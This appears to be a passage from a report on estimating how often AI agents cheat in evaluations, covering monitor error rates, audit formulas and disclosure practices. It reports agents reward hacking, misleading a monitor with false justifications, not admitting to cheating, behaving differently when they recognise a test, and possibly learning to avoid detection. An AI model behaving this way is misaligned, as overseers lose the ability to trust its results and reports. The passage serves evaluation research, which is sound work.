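| 10% | 50% |

If sensitivity is unknown, the audit supports only the lower limit of 4.1%. Sampling error would widen the range further.

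Zhong and colleagues measured sensitivity directly, because they knew every pass on their impossible tasks was false. Their language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that its incorrect code was for "backward compatibility". An evaluator who tested a monitor on simple tasks and then used it on complex ones would therefore underestimate the cheating.

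Known examples can also be too easy. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified, so the monitor may do worse on cases that people overlook. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute, because the models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases.

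The estimate also depends on the false-alarm rate. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts on their tasks, whereas METR's false-alarm rate on more complex tasks was 4.6%. Both missed 16.7% of the cheating. If the audit in the example had METR's false-alarm rate, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 1.9%. If the flagged rate were below 4.6%, the formula would give a negative number, a sign that chance has distorted the result or that the error rates came from unsuitable runs.

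When people check every flag and remove the false alarms, specificity is close to 100% and the formula becomes simpler:

p = confirmed rate / sensitivity

CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench would imply a true rate of 0.6% if sensitivity were 50%, and 3% if it were 10%.

An evaluator can also get an upper limit on the number of runs that involved cheating by checking a random sample of those the audit did not flag. Suppose people check 200 of the 940 unflagged runs and find no cheating. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is 1.5% of unflagged runs, or about 14 runs. If 41 of the flagged runs involved cheating, the total is between 41 and about 55, or 4.1% to 5.5% of all runs. This takes more work than checking only the flagged runs, and it still depends on people recognising cheating.

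### Capability tests and safety tests

In a capability test, an evaluator can often count the false passes because the submitted work still exists. Another grader can run it, or a person can compare it with a leaked fix. The evaluator can also close the leak and run the test again. If the evaluator has found all the cheating, the pass rate the model would have achieved honestly on those runs lies between the score that counts cheating as failure and the score that counts it as success.

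A safety test is meant to predict how a model behaves in real use, which evaluators rarely observe. Developers can check some predictions against later traffic, as OpenAI did with replayed conversations, but outside evaluators usually cannot. The gap between test results and behaviour in real use grows when a model recognises most tests, because it may misbehave several times as often in the tests it does not recognise.

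Some failures are visible in the test itself. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, but that share is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

A fall in detected misbehaviour is especially hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that statements about being tested were far less frequent in GPT-5.6 Sol's output than in GPT-5.5's. This does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests.

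METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a low rate of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if evaluators have separate evidence that they would have caught it. METR argues that traditional pre-release tests cannot provide this evidence, because gathering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

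### What an evaluation report should disclose

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports state the unit of analysis, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, or at least the test configuration and review method. Together with the problems above, these suggest that a reader needs to know:

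- **What the rate counts.** The report should define cheating, say whether failed attempts count, and give the number of cases as well as the percentage.
- **Which runs it covers.** A rate among passing runs or hand-picked examples can be much higher than a rate among all runs.
- **What the agent could reach.** This includes the tests, answers, project history, leftovers from earlier runs and the internet.
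- **How good the review was.** The report should give the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, describe the cases used to measure them, and say whether people checked any unflagged runs.
- **How the score treats cheating and crashes.** If the choice matters, the report should give the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did.
- **Whether the model recognised the test.** For a safety test, the report should include silent recognition if the evaluator can measure it, and the method used.

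Missing details can make scores incomparable without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred set-up, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts. Published logs also let outsiders assess afterwards how the leak through project history had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard.

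Transcripts also help evaluate safety. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. CAISI suggests that evaluators who have to keep some tasks secret publish transcripts for a representative subset.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, is a good example of disclosure. It counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acted on it and the commands alone show its purpose. The agent need not have stated a motive, because models differ in how much reasoning they reveal. People checked every counted case. The published data include the reward each attempt received and 11 borderline cases that the audit left out, so a reader who prefers a stricter rule can recalculate the rate.

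The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two models from the coding company Poolside. The developers removed leaked project history from the test environments, ran a judge over every evaluation run and added manual review. They report finding no "significant reward hacking". Readers would need the number of confirmed cases and the judge's error rates to estimate how much cheating may still have occurred.

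METR discloses that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
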